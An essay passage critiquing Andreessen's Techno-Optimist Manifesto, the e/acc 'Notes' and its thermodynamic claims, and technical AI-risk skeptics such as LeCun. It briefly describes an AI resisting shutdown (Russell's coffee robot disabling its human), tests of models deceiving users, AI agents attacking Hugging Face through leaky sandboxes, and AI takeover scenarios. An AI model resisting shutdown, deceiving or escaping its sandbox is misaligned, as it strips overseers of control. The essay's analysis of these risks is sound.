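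Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or do 100 translations in an hour, and a person can write one report or do five translations. The AI gives up one report for each translation, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so the person has a comparative advantage in translation. Now suppose the AI costs $2 an hour to rent. It produces translations for two cents each, so nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour. The person can still do useful work, but they can't live on the pay. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but American farmers still got rid of most of them.

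The economics writer Noah Smith made a better version of the argument in 2024. He argued that if computing power is scarce, companies will save AI for its most valuable uses and bid up its price, so people could keep plenty of well-paid work. That may turn out to be true, but it depends on AI staying expensive, and Andreessen wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". In 1821 Ricardo himself added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that he had been wrong about machines, and that replacing workers with them could hurt workers as a class.

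### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder" is the most serious accusation in the manifesto, and he spends two sentences on it. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI will prevent deaths, for example from disease, car crashes and pandemics.
2. If people slow AI down, it will prevent those deaths later, so some people will die whom it would have saved.
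3. Stopping something that would have saved people's lives is a form of murder.
4. So slowing AI down is a form of murder.

Much of this is reasonable. AI probably will save many lives, and it is easy to overlook the people who die because a treatment arrived late. Step 3 is also stronger than it looks, because Andreessen is talking about people who block a rescue, which is much worse than failing to attempt one.

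But the argument says nothing about deaths that AI might cause. To conclude that any slowing costs lives overall, Andreessen needs a further premise, which is that going slower wouldn't prevent more deaths than it caused. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose AI would prevent one million deaths a year, so that a one-year delay costs a million lives. Suppose also that the delay gives researchers time to lower the probability that AI kills all eight billion people by an amount *r*. The expected number of lives saved is then *r* × 8 billion, and the delay breaks even when

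*r* = 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125

That is 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000, about an American's chance of dying in a traffic crash in a given year. If the delay lowers the risk by more than that, it saves more lives than it loses. Even if AI would prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year, the break-even point would be only 0.75 percentage points.

This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that a delay lowers the risk. It might not, if researchers waste the year or a more careless developer takes the lead, and it could even raise the risk. Andreessen could therefore repair the argument by showing that delay doesn't make AI safer. Saying, as Verdon has, that the probability of catastrophe is "zero or near zero" wouldn't be enough, because many people would call 1 in 1,000 near zero,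 and a delay that removed an eighth of that risk would break even.

The word "any" is also a problem, since it covers a two-week pause to test a model as well as a ten-year ban. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a popular sedative, until its maker sent more evidence that it was safe. If the drug had saved lives, some people would have died because of the delay. Instead, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Kelsey didn't know that when she first refused, but asking for the evidence was still the right decision.

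### The essay Andreessen wrote first

In his earlier June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) tried to supply some of the sources and argument that the manifesto lacks. The essay contains dozens of links, including one to a summary of a study of who gains from innovation. He goes through five risks and gives reasons for dismissing four.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argues that evolution made animals fight to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

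Andreessen is probably right that an AI wouldn't automatically have an animal's fear of death. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still captures its opponent's queen when that helps it win. People who fear AI catastrophe mostly worry that a very capable system might harm people in pursuit of an objective, without hating them. To answer them, he would have to explain why companies won't build systems that pursue objectives, or why those systems would be harmless.

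Andreessen next objects that the fear isn't scientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were "getting into a danger zone". These are good questions. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether a model deceives its users or resists attempts to shut it down. The questions also apply to Andreessen, who doesn't say what would convince him that AI is dangerous. After asking them, he turns to his opponents' motives and calls their movement a cult.

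The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay and was scathing about this part. He complained that Andreessen had promised to consider the arguments on their merits and then "just called names". That is a little unfair, since the toaster argument is an argument, though not a good one. But Jacobs's criticism is useful because he agrees with Andreessen's conclusion. He writes that he doesn't see any plausible way for AI to kill us all, and he still thinks Andreessen has no rational response to people who do.

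Jacobs thought the section on jobs was much better, saying it addressed the question, sometimes effectively. In that section, Andreessen argues that people who expect mass unemployment commit the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs making those things.

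Many economists would accept this account of the past. Andreessen then applies it to AI that could replace all human labor. He says prices would collapse, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". This argument shows that there will be more work, but if AI can do the new jobs too, it isn't clear why entrepreneurs would hire people to do them.

Andreessen also says that this cycle would lead to "a material utopia". By October he was insisting that techno-optimists "are not Utopians". Meyer (2023) did not accept this denial in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

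On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owners of AI will get richest by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did by using the profits from expensive cars to develop cheaper ones. This is a good reason to expect that most people will be able to use AI, but it doesn't show that wealth will be evenly spread. Andreessen notes that the same strategy made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

The essay also has factual problems. Andreessen says human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, which seems roughly a hundred times too high, even for rich countries. But he agrees with one of the five fears the essay discusses, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. Readers who dislike his conclusions can still trace the steps behind them and say which one is wrong.

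### Patel's reply and the block

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Patel answered the manifesto with criticism and counterarguments, and Andreessen responded by permanently blocking him on Twitter.

The article misidentifies the essay Patel was answering. He published his reply, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, on 13 June 2023, a week after "Why AI Will Save the World" and four months before the manifesto. Andreessen's blocking of Patel therefore can't show that he refused to discuss the manifesto, though it may show that he refused to discuss the June essay with Patel.

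In his subtitle, Patel challenges the weakest step in the toaster argument, the claim that you will completely control any system you build. He calls this "obviously false" and says a hacker like Andreessen should know better. He is right, because hackers make a living from programs that do things their authors never intended. OpenAI had built and owned the models that attacked Hugging Face, but that didn't prevent the attack.

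In October 2023 Andreessen wrote that people "will always be the masters of technology", without replying to this objection. That looks like dialogic irrationality, but to be sure we would need to know that he had read Patel's piece by then and hadn't answered the point elsewhere. The block suggests that he knew about the piece, but the Wikipedia article gives no date for the block. People block each other for many reasons, and blocking a critic is at most bad manners, since a writer can still answer the criticism.

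### Techno-optimists who argue

Other people have defended techno-optimism with more care. The philosopher John Danaher asked what a defender of the view would have to prove in *Techno-optimism*, a 2022 paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology. He defines it as the view that technology plays a key role in making sure that good prevails over bad. In rough terms, an optimist has to say what counts as good, show that it does or will prevail, and show that technology is a large part of the reason. Danaher thinks all of this is controversial and discusses five criticisms:

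- Optimists may be measuring the wrong things, such as income instead of fairness.
- People may get used to each improvement and want more, like someone on a treadmill.
- Growth may be impossible to sustain.
- The optimism may be irrational, because the evidence doesn't support it.
- Technology may not be enough without good institutions.

Andreessen responds to some of these objections, for instance by saying that nuclear power can sustain growth. But he seems to agree with the treadmill objection without noticing. He says that human wants are infinite and welcomes this because it means there will always be work, but it also means that no amount of abundance will ever satisfy anyone.

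Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form, the belief that people can make things go well if they work at it together, may be defensible. Both forms appear in the manifesto. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "spirals continuously upward" and never ends. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and we are all responsible for it. Deutsch's view is close to Danaher's modest form and hard to reconcile with the claim that the machine always spirals upward.

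Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with much of the manifesto, saying that technology has made people healthier and richer and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he points out that when people have used technology to fix problems it caused, they have had to do so deliberately. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

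Buterin then gives a reason for treating AI differently from earlier inventions. Wars and climate change could kill enormous numbers of people but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. AI may become more capable than people at almost everything, and if it turned against us, there might be no survivors. Buterin claims only that this possibility, which the murder argument leaves out, is likely enough to matter.

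Buterin proposes d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He argues that developers should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and be more careful with the rest. This proposal is specific enough that a skeptic could dispute a particular step, for example by objecting that it is often hard to tell defense from attack, since a tool that finds flaws in software is useful to both sides.

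### Two studies of the manifesto

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure how one-sided AI leaders are. He started with 19 executives and investors and chose the seven who had written the most about technology and society, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. He took two texts from each, published between 2017 and 2025. Andreessen's are the June essay and the manifesto.

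He then labeled individual sentences. A prediction that technology will create a near-perfect world counts as "pro", and an admission of risk counts as "anti". The more important labels count double, and he adjusts the totals for text length. Subtracting the anti total from the pro total gives an adherence score, which measures how strongly a text favors technology. Dividing the smaller total by the sum of both gives a balance score, from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In his worked example, a text with 10 pro points and 5 anti points scores 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance.

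Both of Andreessen's texts scored as extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm. The manifesto and texts by Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and the investor Vinod Khosla had the four strongest pro-technology scores. The manifesto also contained more dismissive language than any other text. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were very one-sided in the opposite direction. Pérez-Urbina charts the scores but does not list exact values.

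Pérez-Urbina also reports that the manifesto was the only text that "acknowledges no concerns at all". That is slightly too strong, since Andreessen calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines take away some choices. Labeling sentences takes a lot of judgment, and Pérez-Urbina doesn't report having a second person label the same texts. He describes the paper as written against the doctrine by "a concerned techno-optimist" and warns readers not to treat the scores as objective measures.

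The scores also don't measure how well a text argues. A sentence that rebuts a concern with a counterargument adds one point to the pro total, while a sentence that dismisses the concern adds two. Both make a pro-technology text look more one-sided, which helps explain how the June essay could score close to the manifesto even though it contains real arguments. A text can also be one-sided for good reason, as a doctor's leaflet on smoking is.

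In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared how the manifesto and two other texts describe the future, society, science and people's power to change course. One was *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. The other was a statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded and which focuses on the harm AI does now, especially to marginalized people.

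They conclude that all three are deterministic. Andreessen expects free markets to bring abundance, MIRI expects extinction, and DAIR expects inequality to get worse, and each presents this future as nearly fixed unless people do what it recommends. This conclusion is partly right, because all three leave little room for getting by through piecemeal adjustments. But a warning that something will happen unless people act isn't fatalism, because it implies that they have a choice, as a patient does when a doctor says they will die without an operation.

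Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, so their results may not apply to other accelerationists or to other people who fear AI. They also put "intelligence multiplier" in quotation marks when describing Andreessen's view, though the phrase isn't in the manifesto. Still, their comparison gives some reason to doubt that only accelerationists write with too much certainty. It doesn't show that the texts are equally well argued. MIRI, for example, argues that AI systems can be expected to pursue goals because such systems are economically useful and the leading companies are deliberately trying to build them.

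### Does a manifesto need arguments?

The economist Joshua Gans thought people were taking the manifesto too seriously. He compared it to a love letter to technology and said there was nothing wrong with liking technology. On this view, critics are judging the manifesto by the standards of a research paper, such as the need for citations, when it was never meant to be one.

People who fear AI catastrophe have reasonably used the same excuse. In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no argument. Its purpose was to show that many well-known people agreed. Anyone who wanted reasons could find them elsewhere, such as in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on the subject by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement.

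Andreessen can say the same about the manifesto, at least in part. He had written about jobs and extinction in June. That summer he also gave the newsletter Stratechery a long interview, published as *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. After the manifesto he discussed it at length with James Pethokoukis. Pethokoukis wasn't likely to press him very hard, since he wrote in the introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with.

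So it would be unfair to conclude from the manifesto alone that Andreessen has no arguments. But this excuse covers only claims he has defended elsewhere, and the June essay doesn't supply the premise that the murder argument needs. The excuse is also weaker for a text of 5,200 words than for one of 22. Andreessen had room to cite an economist, draw a conclusion from the citation and present it as proved by writing "QED".

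## The physics argument for acceleration

Andreessen argues mostly from economics. Jezos and bayeslord had started from physics, fifteen months before the manifesto. They call *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* "quickly put together", and readers have to connect many of the points for themselves, but most of it fits into one argument:

1. Physics favors matter that captures more energy and uses it up.
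2. Life, intelligence and markets are all cases of this.
3. So the future favors greater intelligence.
4. So we should speed the process up, following the "will of the universe".

Only step 1 is physics, and Jezos and bayeslord simplified it a great deal. A reader who knows no physics might think all four steps are science, because one author is a physicist and the text names theorems.

### Running the film backwards

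Suppose someone films a billiard ball rolling to a stop. Friction turns its motion into heat, which warms the cloth very slightly. The laws of motion would also allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth all happen to push at once and set the ball rolling. It is just fantastically unlikely. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how unlikely:

P(reverse) ÷ P(forward) = e^(−Q/T)

Here Q is the heat that goes into the surroundings on the forward path, and T is their temperature, in units that make Q/T a plain number. P(reverse) is the probability of retracing the path if someone reversed every particle's velocity and ran any outside force backwards. If a molecule gives off heat of 2.3T when it changes shape, the reverse change is a tenth as likely. For a gently rolling billiard ball, Q/T is nearly 10^20, so the odds against the reverse have more than 30 billion billion digits.

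The same idea applies to living things. *Limits of predictions in thermodynamic systems* (Marsland and England, 2018) describes a bacterium that divides in twenty minutes and puts the probability of the two bacteria turning back into one in that time at around e^(−10^11).

### What dissipation does and doesn't decide

Jeremy England's group at MIT used Crooks's relation to compare two possible futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large number of particles that exchange heat with surroundings at a steady temperature, while an outside force, such as light or shaking, does work on them. If the particles could end up in outcome A or outcome B, then under some simplifying assumptions

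ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where ln is the natural logarithm and each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The four terms are:

- **S**, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome. Messy outcomes have more arrangements than tidy ones, so they are likelier.
- **R**, the logarithm of the probability of going back to the start. Oddly, an easy return makes an outcome likelier, because a low barrier helps traffic in both directions.
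- **Ψ**, the average amount of heat that the particles dissipate on the way to the outcome, divided by T. To dissipate energy is to turn it into heat that can do no more useful work, which increases entropy (roughly, disorder).
- **Φ**, a correction for how much that heat varies from one run to the next. If the variation follows a bell curve, Φ is half the variance.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long critique of the e/acc argument on the forum LessWrong, goes through the slightly different formula in the paper's 2016 published version. The first term in that formula measures how close an outcome is to thermal equilibrium, the state a system settles into when nothing disturbs it. Outcomes closer to equilibrium are more likely. The other three terms play much the same role as before.

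England called the effect of the last two terms dissipative adaptation. His group illustrated it with a particle that starts in the middle hollow of three. An outside force makes the left hollow, and the wall between it and the middle one, rise and fall together. Most hops to the left happen when the wall is low. The left hollow is low then too, so the particle drops further and gives off heat. To get back, it has to climb a wall of full height. If that height is ten times T, the particle is about 27 times as likely to hop left as right, averaged over a full cycle. The more likely direction is the one that dissipates energy, but only because the group made S and R equal on both sides.

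Even then, the outcome that dissipates more can be less likely. In an invented example, outcomes A and B have equal S and R. On the way to A, the particles dissipate 10 units on average with a standard deviation of 4, so Ψ − Φ is 10 − 8, or 2. On the way to B, they dissipate 6 units on average with a standard deviation of 1, so Ψ − Φ is 6 − 0.5, or 5.5. B is therefore e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely as A. Perunov and colleagues themselves say that a path that maximizes average dissipation alone isn't necessarily a likely one. Much of the heat may come from cycles that end where they began, which add as much to Φ as to Ψ.

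Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to more entropy. The word "exponentially" is fair because a small difference in Ψ can change the odds a lot. But they leave out the other three terms and the phrase "other things being equal".

They also infer from Ψ that the particles will go on dissipating energy after reaching an outcome, but Ψ measures only the heat given off on the way there. A reader commenting on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England warned that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A glass that absorbs energy from a singer's voice may shatter, and the shards absorb much less.

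### A tree, two planets and the universe

The LessWrong critic finds no mistakes in England's derivation but doubts that it can predict much about life. The critic first imagines a tree inside a barrier that lets light and heat through but not matter. The tree catches sunlight, stores some of it as sugar, burns the sugar and gives off heat. Without the tree, the light would hit the soil and turn into heat anyway. So the tree gains little or no advantage from dissipation, and it eventually dies and rots.

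Some readers thought this argument was too hasty. One replied that a tree does dissipate more than bare ground. The critic answered that this depends on details such as the color of the soil, and that photosynthesis is inefficient anyway, with even sugar cane converting only about 8% of the light. Another reader suggested drawing the boundary around a patch of air a hundred meters up, where sunlight passes straight through. Anything there that could absorb light would greatly increase dissipation within the boundary, whatever happened on the ground below. This is a good defense of England's idea, and it may well matter for how life began. But it doesn't help e/acc much, because you can't use a principle to predict where civilization is going if the result depends on where you draw the boundary.

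The second test compares Mercury with the Earth. Mercury has 0.38 times the Earth's radius but gets 4.6 to 10.6 times as much sunlight per square meter, so in total it receives between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight as the Earth. It turns that light into heat without any life. This isn't a strict test, since the formula compares two futures of one system, not two different systems. But it does show that you can't tell whether anything lives on a planet from how much energy the planet dissipates. You would have to study its chemistry, as you would without the formula.

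Jezos and bayeslord want to follow the "will" of the universe, but England's formula applies only to systems on which an outside force keeps doing work. Although the Sun supplies energy to the Earth, nothing outside the universe supplies energy to it, as far as anyone knows. Ordinary thermodynamics therefore applies, and the universe as a whole is slowly running out of usable energy. Jezos and bayeslord could limit the principle to places near a star, where any civilization is likely to be. They would then need to know the details of each place, as with the planets.

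Even if we set all this aside, the way to maximize entropy would be to make black holes. Nearly all the entropy in the observable universe belongs to the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and most of the rest belongs to black holes. The critic imagines a civilization that uses the entire energy output of the Milky Way and steers apart two small black holes that were about to merge near an inhabited system. The critic estimates that preventing the merger would avoid more entropy than the civilization could produce in 3 trillion years. The usual estimates of the galaxy's brightness suggest a figure closer to a few hundred billion years. That is still many times the age of the universe, so the civilization would leave the universe with less entropy than if it had never existed.

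### From particles to markets

Perunov and colleagues (2016) work through two examples, the hopping particle and a population of two types of self-copying things, then discuss a "possible analogy" with how living things adapt. Jezos and bayeslord go much further, calling evolution a special case of the principle and intelligence a faster version of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which directs resources to the useful ones, as "a form of intelligence".

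The comparison is quite interesting, but treating it as physics would require estimating the four terms for an economy, and Marsland and England explain why that is hard even for much simpler systems. The formulas depend on averages that extremely rare events can dominate. Suppose a process dissipates 50 units of heat in almost every run, but none in one run in a million. The quantity to average is e^(−heat), and that rare run accounts for almost all of the average. Someone who watched a thousand runs would probably conclude that Ψ − Φ was 50, when it is about 14. Leaving out the rare runs, as the 2014 paper does, only moves the difficulty into R, because nobody knows the probability of an economy running backwards.

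Markets don't simply reward energy use, either. A company that does the same job with less fuel usually makes more money, and Verdon's own company, Extropic, advertises its chips by how much energy they could save. He could reply that greater efficiency leads people to find more uses for energy and consume more of it overall, as the economist William Stanley Jevons argued about coal in 1865. That often happens, but it is a claim about buyers and prices, which economists can test without Crooks's relation.

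Jezos and bayeslord rely on R. A. Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection for their case against regulation. In the theorem's simplest form, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If half the companies in an industry grow by 2% a year and half by 4%, the average growth rate is 3%, and it starts to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster companies make up more of the industry. If the halves instead grow by 0% and 6%, the average is still 3%, but it starts to rise nine times as fast. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society should protect variety, and that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing it.

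Fisher's theorem is narrower than this because it concerns only genetic variance and the part of the change that natural selection causes directly. A population's average fitness can still fall if its surroundings get worse. More importantly, "fitness" means success at multiplying. Selection also works on the cells in a tumor, and a more varied tumor is better at evolving resistance to drugs, which harms the patient. In a market, some companies grow by making better products and others by hiding the dangers of bad ones. Regulation can remove variety, but it can also preserve it, as when competition law stops one company from buying all the others.

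Variety is safest when failures stay small. If a start-up goes bankrupt, the others carry on and may learn from it. If one failed AI project could kill everyone, more projects with more varied methods would mean more chances for that to happen. The underlying dispute is whether an AI project could do that, and Fisher's theorem is irrelevant to that question.

The best argument in the *Notes* doesn't depend on physics or biology. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators work from crude models of a complicated society, that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a mistake or corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in the 1940s. People who fear AI should take the argument seriously, since some of them want a single international body to control the most powerful systems. In a side note, Jezos and bayeslord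 imagine an archipelago of small states with different systems of government competing for members. This is consistent with their argument against central control, though some of those states would probably choose to regulate AI very strictly.

### Does the future favor intelligence?

Jezos and bayeslord say that higher intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because it helps organizations find and use resources. Human history gives this some support, since our population was small a few hundred thousand years ago and we now use a large share of the planet's land.

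The longer history of life gives this argument less support. Life has existed for more than three and a half billion years, yet animals, the only living things with brains, make up less than 1% of it by weight of carbon. Plants make up about 80%, and they capture far more sunlight than we do. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to help it find somewhere to settle, then attaches itself to a rock and digests most of that brain, which now uses more energy than it is worth. Intelligence is useful only in some circumstances. It may prove enormously useful in the case of AI, but we would learn that from studying AI and the economy.

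Even if intelligence wins, it might not be a kind that anyone would want. Jezos and bayeslord don't mind whether future minds are biological, but they care about what they call the "light of consciousness". By that standard, a galaxy full of "zombies", systems that act intelligently without experiencing anything, would be a disaster. They dismiss the danger in one sentence, saying that zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious minds.

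They cite nothing for this claim. It has some support, since evolution did produce conscious animals, possibly because consciousness was useful. But machines may not need a trait that was useful in evolution, just as airplanes fly without feathers. The thermodynamic half of the claim is weaker, because none of the four terms in England's formula measures consciousness. If an unconscious system did everything a conscious mind did and gave off the same heat, the formula would give both the same odds. A physicist who thought consciousness made a difference would have to show that it changed what a system did, which would be a discovery about minds. According to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016), England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded.

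In July 2026 roon, a pseudonymous poster who works at OpenAI, raised a related objection that a single pattern that happened to be good at replicating could take over. This is awkward for e/acc because someone can accept most of its argument, that the universe favors whatever captures energy and copies itself, and still raise the objection. An algal bloom does both and can spread across a lake in a few weeks, but when the algae die, their decay uses up the oxygen and kills the fish. The LessWrong critic similarly worries that the best replicator might be a mindless machine for making paperclips.

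The *Notes* offer a possible reply to roon. Jezos and bayeslord say that an adaptive system will outperform a static one on "sufficiently long timescales", so a pattern that wiped out all its rivals would eventually fail because it would have nothing left to adapt with. That may be right. In 1845, Ireland's poor depended largely on one variety of potato, which failed badly when a new disease arrived. But the principle wouldn't have helped the people who died in the famine that followed, about a million in all. If an AI system took over and then collapsed after ten thousand years, the principle would have held and humanity would still be gone. The value of variety also doesn't show that fast, unregulated competition will preserve it, and roon's objection is that it might not.

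### The will of the universe

Step 4 goes from what the universe does to what people should do. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality tended to slip from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers now call this the is–ought problem. People can't work out what to do from a fact about the world unless they also assume something about what is worth wanting.

Even if the physics is correct, it doesn't show that people should help the universe do what it tends to do. The first comment under the *Notes* gives an example. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat it but won't, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. He then explains the nitrogen cycle. All his facts could be correct, and you would still look for another doctor. The critic on LessWrong has a similar example. For most of history, a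 large share of children died in infancy from natural causes, and people were right to prevent those deaths. Thomas Henry Huxley, a fierce defender of Darwin's theory, also thought that moral progress meant fighting the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it.

It is also strange to urge people to obey a law of physics. If physics makes greater intelligence inevitable, nobody needs a movement to bring it about, and if people can choose otherwise, the physical tendency toward it can't be very strong. Jezos and bayeslord have a fair answer to this part of the objection. They want to help the process along, and it makes sense to help with something that would probably happen anyway, as a nurse does by cleaning a wound that would probably heal. But the nurse cleans the wound because the patient wants to get better, and wouldn't try to speed up an infection just because the body had a natural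 tendency to develop one.

The argument needs a value, and Jezos and bayeslord introduce one by changing a word. Near the beginning of the *Notes*, matter captures free energy and converts it to "more entropy". By the time they reach the will of the universe, civilizations are converting free energy to "utility". A forest fire may turn fuel into waste heat faster than a hospital does without being more useful. England's formula is about waste heat, while nearly everything attractive in the *Notes*, such as a growing civilization that spreads to the stars, depends on utility. The critic compares measuring a civilization by its entropy to judging a chef's meal by the excrement it becomes.

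Verdon has since given a better reason, in the slogan "accelerate or die". If a culture has to grow to survive, then people who want their culture to survive should want it to grow. This avoids Hume's error, because the value is explicit and most people share it. But the conclusion now depends on the prediction that going faster makes survival more likely. People who fear AI also want to survive, but they think going faster makes survival less likely, and thermodynamics can't settle which prediction is right.

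### Sources and critics

Jezos and bayeslord showed where their claims came from better than Andreessen did. They name England, Crooks, Fisher and Nick Land, and they link to the paper by England's group, so a skeptical reader could find the formula and see what they left out. They make a small slip, of the kind you would expect in quick notes, by calling Crooks's result a "fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that normally refers to an older and more limited result.

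Others had overstated the physics before them. England told Quanta Magazine in 2014 that if you shine light on a random clump of atoms for long enough, it shouldn't be so surprising that you get a plant. In the plain-language summary of the 2016 paper, Perunov and colleagues say that the probability of reaching a state is "proportional to the thermodynamic flux that occurs on the way". This flux is roughly the flow of dissipated energy, but their formula includes other terms. Someone who read only the summary could conclude something close to step 1. Verdon has less excuse than most readers, since he is a theoretical physicist and could follow the formula.

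England became more careful, at least in public. In 2017 the novelist Dan Brown used England's work in *Origin* to suggest that physics had made God unnecessary, and England objected in The Wall Street Journal. His 2018 review with Marsland is largely about what results like theirs can't predict. Neither was a response to e/acc, but they suggest he would disapprove of treating his equations as a guide to how to live.

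Dissipative adaptation is still a serious hypothesis that passed peer review, not a crackpot theory in Anderson's sense, but Jezos and bayeslord applied it far outside the conditions under which anyone had derived it. They also expressed no doubt about claims that had no support at all, such as the one about zombies. A layperson couldn't have spotted the missing terms in the formula but could have noticed that they gave no reason for a claim about consciousness, or that they had replaced entropy with utility.

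It is harder to say whether they answered their critics. The first comment under their post clearly states the is–ought problem, and neither of them seems to have replied to it there. One reader called the LessWrong critique excellent and regretted that it was getting so little attention, so Verdon may never have seen it. He was still discussing the subject in July 2026, when Manifold's interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* included a chapter of about 23 minutes on e/acc's physics framework. To call this dialogic irrationality, a critic would need a specific objection that Verdon had read and then ignored. His debate with Connor Leahy would be a good place to look, since he must have heard what Leahy said.

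## How technical skeptics of AI risk argue

Technical skeptics of AI risk argue from how engineers design AI systems, what intelligence is, or how slowly people change the way they work. They seldom mention thermodynamics. Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best known, and they don't all agree.

### LeCun on design

LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now fear an AI catastrophe, but LeCun doesn't. He thinks an AI system will have only the drives its designers give it. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

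LeCun's argument begins much like Andreessen's toaster argument, but LeCun also explains how a safe system would work. His 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with a "world model", a component that predicts what will happen if the machine takes a certain action. A second component assigns a penalty to each predicted outcome, and the machine chooses the actions with the lowest total penalty. Engineers would fix some of these penalties permanently so that the machine couldn't unlearn them. If harming a person carried a very high penalty, a household robot would reject any plan that it predicted would hurt someone.

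In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell gave Yann LeCun a toy example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and that a human might switch off. The robot's best strategy is to disable the human first. LeCun replied that a designer would have to be incompetent to leave out safeguards, and that people could add new ones if they saw unexpected bad behavior. His reply addresses Russell's example, but such safeguards work only if the robot predicts the harm and the engineers have defined "harm" well. Adding new ones later also assumes that the first bad behavior will leave people able to add them.

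OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about incidents like this one and isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He says the agents did what people had asked them to do. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a program away from real systems, and calls the incidents "totally preventable".

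LeCun is probably right about the cause, but people who fear an AI catastrophe mostly expect this kind of carelessness to cause it. The Chernobyl disaster was also preventable. LeCun gives a reason to think that good engineering can prevent a catastrophe, but not that every company will do the engineering.

In October, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, he thinks that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no machine will suddenly become powerful enough to rule us. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But flying is safe largely because regulators certify every design and investigate every crash, and even so, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, partly because of badly designed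 software.

LeCun also has a company to promote. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI, and that he considers large language models a dead end. AMI would benefit if investors shared that view. He doesn't hide this interest, though, and he was already criticizing language models at Meta while it was spending billions on them.

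### Mitchell on intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks many predictions about AI rest on a poor understanding of intelligence. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she describes four common fallacies. One is assuming that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. She repeats an old joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Another is assuming that intelligence is pure reasoning, which could be separated from a body, emotions and values and then increased without limit.

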